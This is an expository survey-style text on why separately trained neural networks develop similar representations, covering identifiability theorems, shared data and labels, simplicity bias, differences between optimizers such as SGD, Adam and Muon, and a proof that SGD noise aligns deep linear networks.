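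Engineers also choose how to make the positive pairs, usually by cropping or recolouring an image. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a theorem by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues that covers this case. The theorem divides the hidden variables into content, which both members of a pair share, and style, which can change between them. Contrastive training then recovers the content. If engineers recolour the images, colour counts as style and the network need not encode it. Two networks could therefore both leave colour out of their representations only because their designers recoloured the training images.

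### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that networks whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different representations.

The reason is that the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses ratios of probabilities. Suppose two models are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a billion, and the other reverses them. The ratio of "spaceship" to "chair" is 1,000 in the first model and 1/1,000 in the second, and it affects the representation as much as any other ratio. But the usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, weights each answer by its probability, so these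 two answers add less than 0.00001 to it.

Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that arrange the same clusters of inputs in different orders. As the researchers lengthened the answer vectors, both models became more certain of the same answers. The KL divergence between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between their representations stayed near 0.001.

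They found something similar in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The networks had almost equal test errors, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. Their predictions were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1), so this pair shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it does not test whether nearly equal predictions would. The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves few ways to place ten clusters next to one another.

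In a simpler task, wider networks learned more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the inductive biases of larger models may be responsible. If so, the objective narrows the possible solutions, but something else must lead networks to similar ones among those that remain.

### Why pictures and text could lead to the same similarities

Huh and colleagues argue that even networks with different kinds of data can converge if they share a contrastive objective. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of events. Each event produces one picture and one text, and no two events produce the same picture or the same text. A network learns to tell pictures that occurred close together in time from pictures paired at random. As with word2vec, the optimum is a form of PMI:

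$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+c .$$

Because pictures and events correspond one to one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their events, and so have the same PMI. The same is true of the texts, so both networks learn the same table of similarities, apart from the constant $c$. Centering removes the constant, so CKA would be 1. The argument also requires that inner products can represent the PMI table and that "close together" means the same thing for both networks.

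As a test, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur near one another in CIFAR-10 images. Representations based on these counts arranged the colours roughly as language models do and as people perceive them.

The one-to-one condition is demanding. Suppose sunrises and sunsets are equally common, and that breakfast occurs 1.8 times as often as chance near a sunrise but only 0.2 times as often near a sunset. In pictures that distinguish the two, the PMI with breakfast is 0.59 for sunrise and −1.61 for sunset. If every caption reads "sun on the horizon", the two rates average to 1 and the PMI is zero. Even at its optimum, the text network then learns no association between the sun and breakfast. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover such cases, and suggest that the information shared by the two kinds of data limits how well the networks can align.

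### The same world, the same sample or the same labels

"Shared data" can mean three things. Two networks may learn from data about the same world, with the same kinds of objects and events. They may learn from the same sample of that world, such as the same scraped web pages. Or they may learn from the same human labels or captions, which reflect what people find worth distinguishing. Only the first kind of sharing would support the idea that the world itself causes convergence.

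Researchers can rarely separate the causes of similar representations in large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data are unattainable for current models. The language model families Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo use overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia. Vision models trained on captioned web images also have overlapping data. Comparing a vision model with a language model avoids most direct overlap, but the captions used for the comparison are still human descriptions.

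Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models from scratch and controlled what the models in each pair had in common. Their architecture was always the same. The image models were classifiers trained on three collections of photographs and an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) trained on one of these. The language models were trained on collections such as Shakespeare's works and simple stories. The researchers repeated each comparison with ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models and measured CKA on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

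In the first experiment, both models learned the same classes, but the share of identical training examples varied from none to all. Similarity generally rose with the overlap, with a few exceptions for the autoencoder. The second experiment varied how many classes the two models had in common or, for the language models, how many text collections they shared. This changed the task, but also the number of examples the models shared.

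The ColorShapeDigit800K image set was made to isolate the effect of the task. Each picture contains a shape and a digit in some colour. Both classifiers were trained on the same pictures, and only the labels varied. At the lowest level of overlap, one network was trained to classify the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each was trained to classify two attributes, one of them shared. At the highest level, both were trained to classify all three. CKA between the two networks rose with the overlap.

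Li and colleagues summarized the three experiments by mutual information, which measures how much the degree of overlap reveals about the CKA score.

| What the models increasingly shared | What stayed constant | Mutual information |
|---|---|---:|
| Training examples | Classes | 0.360 |
| Attributes in the labels | Images | 0.566 |
| Classes, and examples with them | Number of classes per model | 0.747 |

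They conclude that task and data together have the strongest effect. But mutual information measures how closely similarity follows the overlap, not how much similarity increases. The rows also combine different datasets and architectures, and the second row comes from a single type of classifier. The number of classes in that experiment rose from 8 or 10 to 800, so the tasks became more detailed as well as more alike. The combined effect also did not hold for familiar images from two of the three photograph collections, where similarity fell as the classifiers shared more classes.

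The relabelled images are still good evidence that human labels can make networks' representations more similar. Captions seem to have the same effect. In Huh and colleagues' experiment with pictures and captions, vision models trained to match images with captions aligned best with language models, and this alignment fell after further training to classify images.

The experiment varied only how many training examples the two networks shared. Even when they shared none, both learned from the same collection, with the same types of photographs and the same classes.

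### Training on different data and different tasks

Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a small trained layer to connect part of a network trained on ImageNet (labeled photographs of objects) to part of one trained on Places (labeled photographs of scenes). The combined network still performed well, and the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. The two networks had thus developed compatible features from different photographs and labels. But both were convolutional and had learned from photographs that people chose to take.

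A cleaner approach is to define an artificial world and generate different data from it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) does this and finds that models trained on entirely separate sets of tasks develop aligned representations. The tasks have only the underlying world in common, so the result partly supports the claim of Huh and colleagues that many tasks push networks towards one solution. But the aligned models did not necessarily handle new information in the same way. When the researchers added new entities to the world and trained the models further, certain tasks caused the models to encode these entities separately from the rest of their representation of the world.

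### Does the objective determine which networks agree?

Two networks may represent animals alike but satellite images differently. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, then checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one collection were also most similar on another. The average correlation between collections was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over.

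Some pairs of vision models represent images more similarly than others. Ciernik and colleagues found that how well this ranking of pairs carries over from one image dataset to another depends mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture or size. The ranking was most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without human labels or captions. It was least stable between models trained on captions and models trained on class labels. They suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, which are less useful for images outside them.

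The caption-trained models were the most alike on individual collections, but the ranking of their similarities was less consistent across collections than that of the self-supervised models. If captions make networks agree on familiar categories, a high similarity score on ordinary photographs may partly reflect shared human descriptions.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because only caption-trained models had used the very largest datasets, and all models trained on one large version of ImageNet had learned from class labels. On datasets limited to one kind of object, models that performed similarly well tended to have similar representations. But on ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well despite low similarity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one representation allows good performance.

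### Alignment appears early in training

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that most of the alignment between networks appears long before they approach a solution to their task. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, they found the best rotation between the two representations and measured how well the units correlated. If networks converge because few representations solve a difficult task, they should instead become more alike as they approach the solution.

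Nearly all of the eventual alignment was present after one epoch, well before accuracy peaked. The same was true of a contrastive network trained without labels. Vision transformers also showed no systematic increase after the first epoch. In pairs of small language models from the Pythia family, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, while next-word prediction kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

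Kapoor and colleagues conclude that input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics matter more to alignment than the final solution to the task. Results for the earliest convolutional layers support part of this conclusion, since those layers were already well aligned before training and changed little afterwards.

However, the task may have its effect early, since one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labeled images. Kapoor and colleagues did not determine when within the first epoch the alignment arises, and they note that their measures may miss later changes. Both networks in each pair also had the same task throughout, so the timing can't show what would have happened with different tasks. Li and colleagues did test this, and found that different labels for the same images make networks less alike.

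The timing of the alignment is a more serious problem for explanations based on the identifiability theorems. The theorems describe networks at the global optimum, but most of the alignment appears while the networks are still far from it. Its cause must therefore act early in training, when networks learn the features that their data and design make easiest to learn.

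## The preference of gradient descent for simple solutions

Networks usually learn simple features before complicated ones. This simplicity bias is one of the three causes of representational convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed. If training nearly always ends at one of a few simple solutions, separately trained networks have fewer ways to differ. How much of the similarity this explains depends on what "simple" means and on whether the bias comes from the optimizer, the architecture or both.

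### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties of a function or of the network that computes it:

- Low frequency means that the output changes slowly as the input changes.
- Low rank means that the output or the representation varies in only a few independent directions. Effective rank is a version of this count that gives little weight to directions with hardly any variation.
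- Small norm means that the parameters are small, usually as measured by the sum of their squares.
- Short description means that a short program could reproduce the outputs. "Always answer no" is shorter than a list of a hundred arbitrary answers.

A function can have one of these properties without another. For example, a network that copies 64 inputs to 64 outputs computes a function with a very short description but the highest possible rank.

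*Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024) reports a case of the low-rank bias in which networks of different depths had to learn linear functions with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted the functions perfectly, but the error grew with depth and with the rank of the function, even though deeper networks can express more complicated functions. Huh argues that the architecture causes this, but accepts that the optimizer and the data also affect how simple the solutions are.

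### Which solution training reaches

Take a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and one training example that requires $x+2y=5$. Infinitely many pairs fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). With the squared error $\tfrac12(x+2y-5)^2$, the gradient is

$$(x+2y-5)\,(1,\,2).$$

Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters along the direction (1, 2), whatever the size of the error. Training from (0, 0) can only reach points of the form $(t, 2t)$. It stops when $t+4t=5$, at the solution (1, 2).

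This solution has the smallest sum of squares. All solutions lie on a line, and the path from zero meets that line at a right angle, so it ends at the nearest point. Gradient descent from zero also finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares in any other linear problem with more parameters than examples. Two runs from zero will both end at (1, 2), although (5, 0) fits the data equally well. A run that starts at (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8) instead, because gradient descent corrects only the part of the starting point that affects the error.

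Other optimizers reach different solutions. The popular optimizer Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so all parameters move at similar speeds. Its simplest version, sign descent, uses only the sign of each gradient. With sign descent, $x$ and $y$ in the example grow equally and both end at 5/3.

The architecture also affects which solution gradient descent finds. Suppose that each parameter is a product of two others, $x=u_1v_1$ and $y=u_2v_2$. The model can express the same functions as before, but each product now grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If both products start from tiny positive values, $y$ grows much faster because its gradient is twice as large, and the solution depends almost entirely on $y$.

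| Training from zero or very near it | Solution $(x, y)$ | What is smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | sum of squares |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | larger of the two sizes |
| Gradient descent on products | close to (0, 2.5) | sum of the two sizes |

All three solutions are simple in some sense. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the contrast to a broad class of nonlinear classifiers. Gradient descent tends towards the largest margin relative to the sum of squared parameters, and Adam tends towards the largest margin relative to the biggest single parameter.

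It is also sometimes arbitrary whether a bias belongs to the architecture or to the optimizer. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) discuss a method that replaces each parameter with a power of another number. Small parameters then change slowly, and most of them stay near zero. They argue that leaving the network unchanged and scaling each parameter's gradient step by the parameter's size gives the same training dynamics.

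### Strong patterns first

In networks with several layers, gradient descent also affects the order of learning. A linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, and the singular values of their product give the strengths of the patterns, or modes, that it has learned. Let $\lambda$ be a mode's strength in the data and $\theta$ its strength in the network so far. For two layers, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, up to a rescaling of time,

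$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta\,(\lambda-\theta).$$

This assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and layers that start out small, balanced and aligned with the modes. The factor $\theta$ appears because the mode's strength is a product of one number from each layer, and each number's gradient is proportional to the other. While $\theta$ is small, it grows like $e^{\lambda t}$. Starting from $\theta_0$, it reaches half its final strength at

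$$t=\frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac{\lambda}{\theta_0}-1\right).$$

Two modes with strengths 4 and 1 that both start at 0.001 reach half their final strength at times 2.1 and 6.9. When the strong mode reaches that point, the weak one is at less than 1% of its final strength, so the network computes a function that is nearly rank 1. In a single-layer network, where $d\theta/dt=\lambda-\theta$, both modes reach the halfway point together. The order of learning therefore comes from the combination of gradient descent and depth.

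The data determine which modes are strong, and the time needed to learn a mode depends only logarithmically on its starting value. Networks with different random starts will therefore usually learn the modes in the same order. This shared order could help explain why Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the alignment between networks arises so early in training, although their networks were nonlinear and they did not test this explanation.

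### Do most parameter settings already give simple functions?

One way to isolate the optimizer's contribution is to do without one. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks with random parameters mostly compute simple functions. The probability $P(f)$ of getting a function $f$ falls off exponentially with the length $K(f)$ of its description:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

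where $a$ and $b$ are constants. As the subtitle of *Neural Redshift* (2024) puts it, random networks are not random functions.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this bias explains why networks do well on new data. Their networks took seven bits as input and answered yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and about $3\times10^{38}$ such functions exist. They estimated the length of each function's description with a measure based on data compression. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64.

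In networks with a particular activation function, larger random starting parameters weaken the simplicity bias. These networks did much worse on simple targets, and training with a variant of SGD did not fix this. This is because the number of functions with description length $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. A bias of about $2^{-K}$ cancels this growth, but with a weaker bias, complicated functions are together more likely than simple ones. In the weakened networks, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but this did not offset the much larger number of complicated functions.

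An earlier comparison from 2021 found that SGD reaches particular functions about as often as random sampling of parameters that fit the training data. If so, the optimizer does little more than find a typical solution. However, this evidence concerns functions, and the networks of Braun and colleagues show that the same function can be computed with different representations. The size of the starting parameters is also part of the initialization rather than the architecture.

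A more direct test is guess and check, which draws random parameters until a set fits the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found this way did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), identified confounding factors in that experiment and found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Making the networks wider improved results for gradient descent but not for guess and check.

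*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that the answer can depend on a network's width and depth. It compares gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. As these matrices get wider, guess and check deteriorates until it is no better than ignoring the measurements, whereas gradient descent is known to succeed. In the linear case, this is because each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many independent terms. The entries then behave like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. But as the number of matrices grows, guess and check improves until it is perfect, because a product of many random matrices tends to have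 one dominant direction and is therefore already close to low rank.

The strongest recent result in favour of architecture comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They study a network chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit the data, with no preference for simplicity. Suppose that a small network with $d$ layers of $w$ units can compute the correct answers. A large network with $D$ layers of $W$ units can contain a copy of it that ignores the extra units, and the weights leading into those units can then take any value. One small network therefore corresponds to an enormous number of large ones. With $n$ training examples, the probability of error on a new input is at most about

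$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This bound gets weaker as $W$ grows, so it is compatible with the failure of guess and check in very wide networks.

The architecture supplies some of the bias toward simple solutions, but it probably cannot fully explain why this bias would become stronger as networks grow, as Huh and colleagues suppose. If greater width helps only when networks are trained by gradient descent, the optimizer must contribute to that trend. Pascanu and colleagues describe a possible mechanism. Larger networks have many more solutions, so one is more likely to lie near the small starting weights, and gradient descent tends to stop at a nearby solution. An optimizer that took very large steps would lose this effect.

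### SGD, Adam and Muon on the same data

To show that optimizers can change representations, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten digit dataset, one after the other. They used SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one parameter affects the gradients of others. They started all three runs from the same parameters and tuned each optimizer separately. The network trained with Shampoo had a representation of lower effective rank and forgot less of the earlier versions. They offer this single small experiment as an illustration of their position.

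Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD with Adam on data where a simple solution is good but not the best. In their main example, one class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is bent. They prove that, under idealized conditions, gradient descent uses only the horizontal position and draws a straight boundary, while sign descent also uses the vertical position and draws a bent one.

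They then tested networks on images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of digit and vehicle.

| Optimizer | Original network | After retraining only the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| SGD | 0.8% | 71.0% |
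| Adam | 14.2% | 84.7% |

Retraining the last layer on a balanced set of images shows what information the representation contains. Even the network trained with SGD had encoded much of the information about the vehicles, although its answers hardly depended on it. The network trained with Adam had encoded more.

Unlike gradient descent, Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, moves strong and weak directions about equally far in each update. It does this by treating a layer's parameters as a matrix and setting the singular values of each update approximately to 1. In a two-layer linear network, the modes therefore grow at the same rate. If two modes have strengths 4 and 1, the weaker one is fully learned when the stronger one has reached a quarter of its final value.

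*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that the choice of optimizer can prevent a network from finding structure that different inputs share. The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, each with its own connection to a common hidden layer. The underlying task was always the same, but training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output combinations. When trained with SGD, the network developed a hidden layer of approximately rank 4, the true dimension of the task, and handled the other 35 combinations correctly. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it learned the 14 training combinations just as well but memorized them separately, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

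They found something similar in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The version trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, whereas the version trained with Muon did poorly in steps of −2. The tasks in both experiments resemble, on a small scale, learning from pictures and text that describe the same events. A shared representation was available in both, and whether the network learned it depended on the optimizer.

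A preference for simple solutions is not always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose position revealed the correct label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, but when it was bright, SGD came to rely on the pixel and did worse than Muon on digits without it. Gradient descent first learns the strongest feature in the data, which may be an accident of how people collected them.

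Muon's lack of simplicity bias may itself depend on the batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise from small batches can restore the order of learning. Suppose the noise in a gradient has a standard deviation of 1. If the true gradient is 0.1, the noisy one is positive 54% of the time, and its sign averages 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.2, the average is 0.16. Although each update discards the gradient's size, the average update is again roughly proportional to it. For two layers, this gives

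$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\,(\lambda-\theta),$$

so strong modes lead again, though by less than under gradient descent. The lead increases with depth.

Their experiments with larger networks show the same effect, but its size varies. Across the range of batch sizes they tried, the effective rank of one attention matrix in a vision transformer rose by about 42%. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Noise is also not always enough, since Dragutinović and colleagues used batches in the experiment with seven kinds of input too.

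Shampoo and Muon are closely related, but Shampoo gave a lower effective rank than SGD in one study, while the simplified Muon gave a higher one in another. The studies used different tasks and measured the rank of different matrices, so it is too early to say which optimizers find simpler solutions. The comparisons show that changing the optimizer can alter what a network represents even when the data and architecture stay the same, but they did not use CKA or mKNN to measure how similar the resulting representations are.

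### Easy features can make networks look alike

Simplicity bias can raise similarity scores even between networks that compute quite different things. *Representation biases* describes 2024 experiments in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report two properties of a string of binary inputs, an easy one that was a linear function of the inputs and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both from the representation in the same way. But the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the representation, and the hard one for only about 5%.

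CKA exaggerates such a difference, because it squares the entries of the similarity tables. Suppose the two properties are uncorrelated, and ignore the rest of the variance. Compared with a network that represents only the easy property, the network that computes both would score

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.05^2}}\approx0.995.$$

Compared with a network that represents only the hard property, it would score 0.10, even though it computes that property just as well.

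Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern with RSA, which compares the distances between inputs. Networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property did not look particularly similar to one another. In a further test with several properties of each kind, networks trained on hard properties looked more like networks trained on easy ones than like other networks trained on exactly the same task.

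The order of learning is part of the reason. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not disappear. Another part is that a nonlinear function can have several representations that are not linear transformations of one another. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, one network might use units for "at least one is on" and "both are on", while another might use units for "only the first is on" and "only the second is on".

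| Inputs | At least one, both | Only first, only second |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both networks can compute the right answer from these units, one by subtraction and the other by addition. But one network represents the two middle rows identically, while the other represents the top and bottom rows identically, so each discards information that the other keeps.

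The imbalance between easy and hard features also appears in transformers and convolutional networks, and it generally persists with different optimizers. Null calibration does not remove the similarity this imbalance creates. Comparing nearest neighbours does not obviously avoid it either, because the features with the most variance largely determine which inputs are close together.

The deflationary reading of these results is that networks converge mainly on easy features. Lampinen and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, that representations agree so often, when in principle they could differ greatly, because of what may be real constraints on what learning systems can arrive at. They suggest that only some solutions may be efficient to compute, compatible with the required behaviour, or reachable by training. The easy features are also real features of the data and affect the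 networks' behaviour.

The two readings lead to different predictions about hard features. If there are general constraints, networks that solve a hard task should represent it similarly even after the easy features are removed from the comparison. In the experiments with hard properties, they often did not. Even where networks do agree, the source of the constraint matters, because limits on efficient computation could apply to very different kinds of learner, while limits on what gradient descent can reach apply only to systems trained with it.

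## A proof that stochastic gradient descent alone can align two networks

The optimizer's exact contribution to convergence can be derived for one simplified kind of network. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that two such networks can fit their data in infinitely many ways, most of which give them different representations, but that SGD favours the solutions in which the representations match perfectly. The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025).

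### Two views of the same data

The model is an embedded deep linear network, which computes

$$f(x)=M^O\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M^I x .$$

Training changes the matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$. The matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ are invertible and stay fixed. They represent the parts of a larger network before and after the trained part.

Two networks, A and B, learn from the same examples. Each example has features $x$ and a label

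$$y=Vx+\varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the true relation and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages zero and does not depend on $x$. Network A receives $Z_Ax$ as its input and network B receives $Z_Bx$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ can be any invertible matrices. The two inputs are a simple model of pictures and text that carry the same information in different coordinates. Both networks have to predict the same $y$.

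A hidden layer $h_A$ of the first network and a hidden layer $h_B$ of the second are perfectly aligned if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every pair of examples,

$$c\,h_A(x_1)\cdot h_A(x_2)=h_B(x_1)\cdot h_B(x_2).$$

The two similarity tables are then proportional, so linear CKA is 1. According to the theorem, every hidden layer of A is perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of B if both networks are wide enough to represent $V$ and both minimize a certain approximation to what SGD minimizes. The networks may differ in width, depth, starting weights and fixed matrices.

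### Why a perfect fit leaves the representation open

As in the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, we can insert an invertible matrix $T$ and its inverse between two neighbouring layers, as in $(W_{i+1}T)(T^{-1}W_i)$, without changing the error. This changes the hidden layer from $h$ to $T^{-1}h$. The new similarities between inputs are generally proportional to the old ones only if $T$ rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. Almost every invertible matrix stretches some directions more than others, so almost all global minima of the error are unaligned.

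### The term that SGD adds

Gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, stops once it reaches a minimum of the average error. SGD takes steps of a finite size $\eta$ and estimates each gradient from a random batch. To a first approximation, it behaves as if it were minimizing

$$L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell_{\mathcal B}\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the average error and $\ell_{\mathcal B}$ is the error on one batch. Ziyin and colleagues call this sum the entropic loss. At a minimum of $L$, the batch gradients average zero, but the individual ones do not vanish because every batch has its own label noise. They are larger at some minima than at others, and SGD drifts towards minima where they are small.

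Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, demonstrate this with a network that has just two weights and computes $w_2w_1x$. The label is $x+\varepsilon$, and both $x$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1. The fit is best wherever $w_2w_1=1$, which is a hyperbola. On this curve, the gradients for one example are $-2\varepsilon w_2x$ and $-2\varepsilon w_1x$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2=4\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)=4\left(w_1^2+\frac{1}{w_1^2}\right).$$

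This equals 17 at $(2,\tfrac12)$ and 8 at $(1,1)$, which is the lowest possible value. In the simulations, SGD reached the hyperbola quickly and then drifted slowly along it to either $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, depending on where it started.

### Why the form of the input drops out

The proof applies the same reasoning to matrices. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error with respect to a hidden layer $h$. Ziyin and Chuang vary $T$ and find that the expected squared gradient is lowest when

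$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\propto\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Now let $P$ be the whole map from the features $x$ to $h$, including $Z_A$ and the fixed matrix $M^I$, and let $Q$ be the map from $h$ to the output. At the best fit, the remaining error is pure noise, so $g$ is proportional to $Q^\top\varepsilon$. The hidden layer must therefore satisfy two conditions:

$$QP=V,\qquad P\,\Sigma_x P^\top\propto Q^\top\Sigma_\varepsilon\,Q .$$

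$\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ are the covariance matrices of the features and the noise. $Z_A$, the fixed matrices and the number of layers affect only the constant of proportionality. The solutions for $P$ differ only by rotation, reflection and overall scale. Network B must satisfy the same two conditions, so it learns the same representation.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two independent features, each with variance 1. The target is the identity and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, so $y=x+\varepsilon$. Network A receives the features through $Z_A=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, which makes the first feature four times as large. Network B receives them unchanged, so $Z_B=I$. Each network has two layers, both trained.

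For a perfect fit, $W_2W_1Z=I$. Writing $P=W_1Z$, so that $W_2=P^{-1}$, the expected squared gradient for single examples is

$$4\left(2\,\lVert P\rVert_F^2+\lVert Z\rVert_F^2\,\lVert P^{-1}\rVert_F^2\right).$$

$Z$ matters only through the number $\lVert Z\rVert_F^2$, which is 17 for A and 2 for B. If $P$ stretches some direction by a factor $p$, that direction contributes $2p^2+\lVert Z\rVert_F^2/p^2$ to the bracket. This is smallest when $p^4=\lVert Z\rVert_F^2/2$, whatever the direction. $P$ must therefore stretch all directions equally, by 1.71 in A and by 1 in B. Apart from a possible rotation or reflection, the representations are

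$$h_A=1.71\,(x_1,x_2),\qquad h_B=(x_1,x_2),$$

and CKA is 1. The first layer of A is $\mathrm{diag}(0.43,\,1.71)$, which exactly cancels the stretching by $Z_A$.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, leads to a different solution. Suppose gradient flow trains both networks with a very small penalty. Among the perfect fits, this selects the one with the smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$. The two layers then share the work equally, with $W_1=W_2=Z^{-1/2}$. For A, both layers are $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,1)$, which gives

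$$h_A=(2x_1,x_2),\qquad h_B=(x_1,x_2).$$

The squared stretching factors are 4 and 1 in A, and 1 and 1 in B, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4\cdot1+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{4^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=\frac{5}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt2}\approx0.86 .$$

The outputs of A and B are the same under both training methods.

### Six ways to break the alignment

Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions under which perfect alignment fails:

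- Weight decay balances the sizes of the layers' weights instead of their gradients, and the balanced weights depend on $Z$.
- Gradient flow keeps the difference $W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}-W_iW_i^\top$ at its starting value, so networks that start differently end up with different representations.
- Transforming one network's labels changes both the target and the noise, and the preferred representation depends on both.
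- A network may get stuck at a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the error is not at a minimum. At a saddle point, it has learned only some of the directions in $V$.
- Each network's inputs may contain features that the other's lack. If the labels depend on these features, the networks have to represent different things.
- SGD cannot settle where the error curves too steeply for its step size, a limit called the edge of stability. For some choices of $Z$, the aligned solution lies in such a region.

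The worked example shows the effect of labels. Suppose A receives the original features, but its labels, including the noise, are multiplied by $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Its preferred representation is then proportional to $(4x_1,x_2)$, and its CKA with B falls to $17/(\sqrt{257}\sqrt2)$, or about 0.75. Stretching the inputs by the same matrix had no effect on CKA. Ziyin and Chuang note that experiments have not yet confirmed this dependence on labels.

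Identical labels give the two networks a common set of coordinates. A vision model that fills in hidden patches and a language model that predicts words share no such labels, so the theorem is a poor model of the original experiment with pictures and captions. It better describes two classifiers that receive the same images in different formats and learn from the same labels.

Even the noise in the labels affects the representation. Arditi and colleagues show that, for the identity target, SGD favours

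$$P^\top P=\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}.$$

If the noise has 16 times as much variance in the first coordinate as in the second, the representation is proportional to $(2x_1,x_2)$, although the best prediction is still $x$. Trained networks closely matched theoretical predictions like this one.

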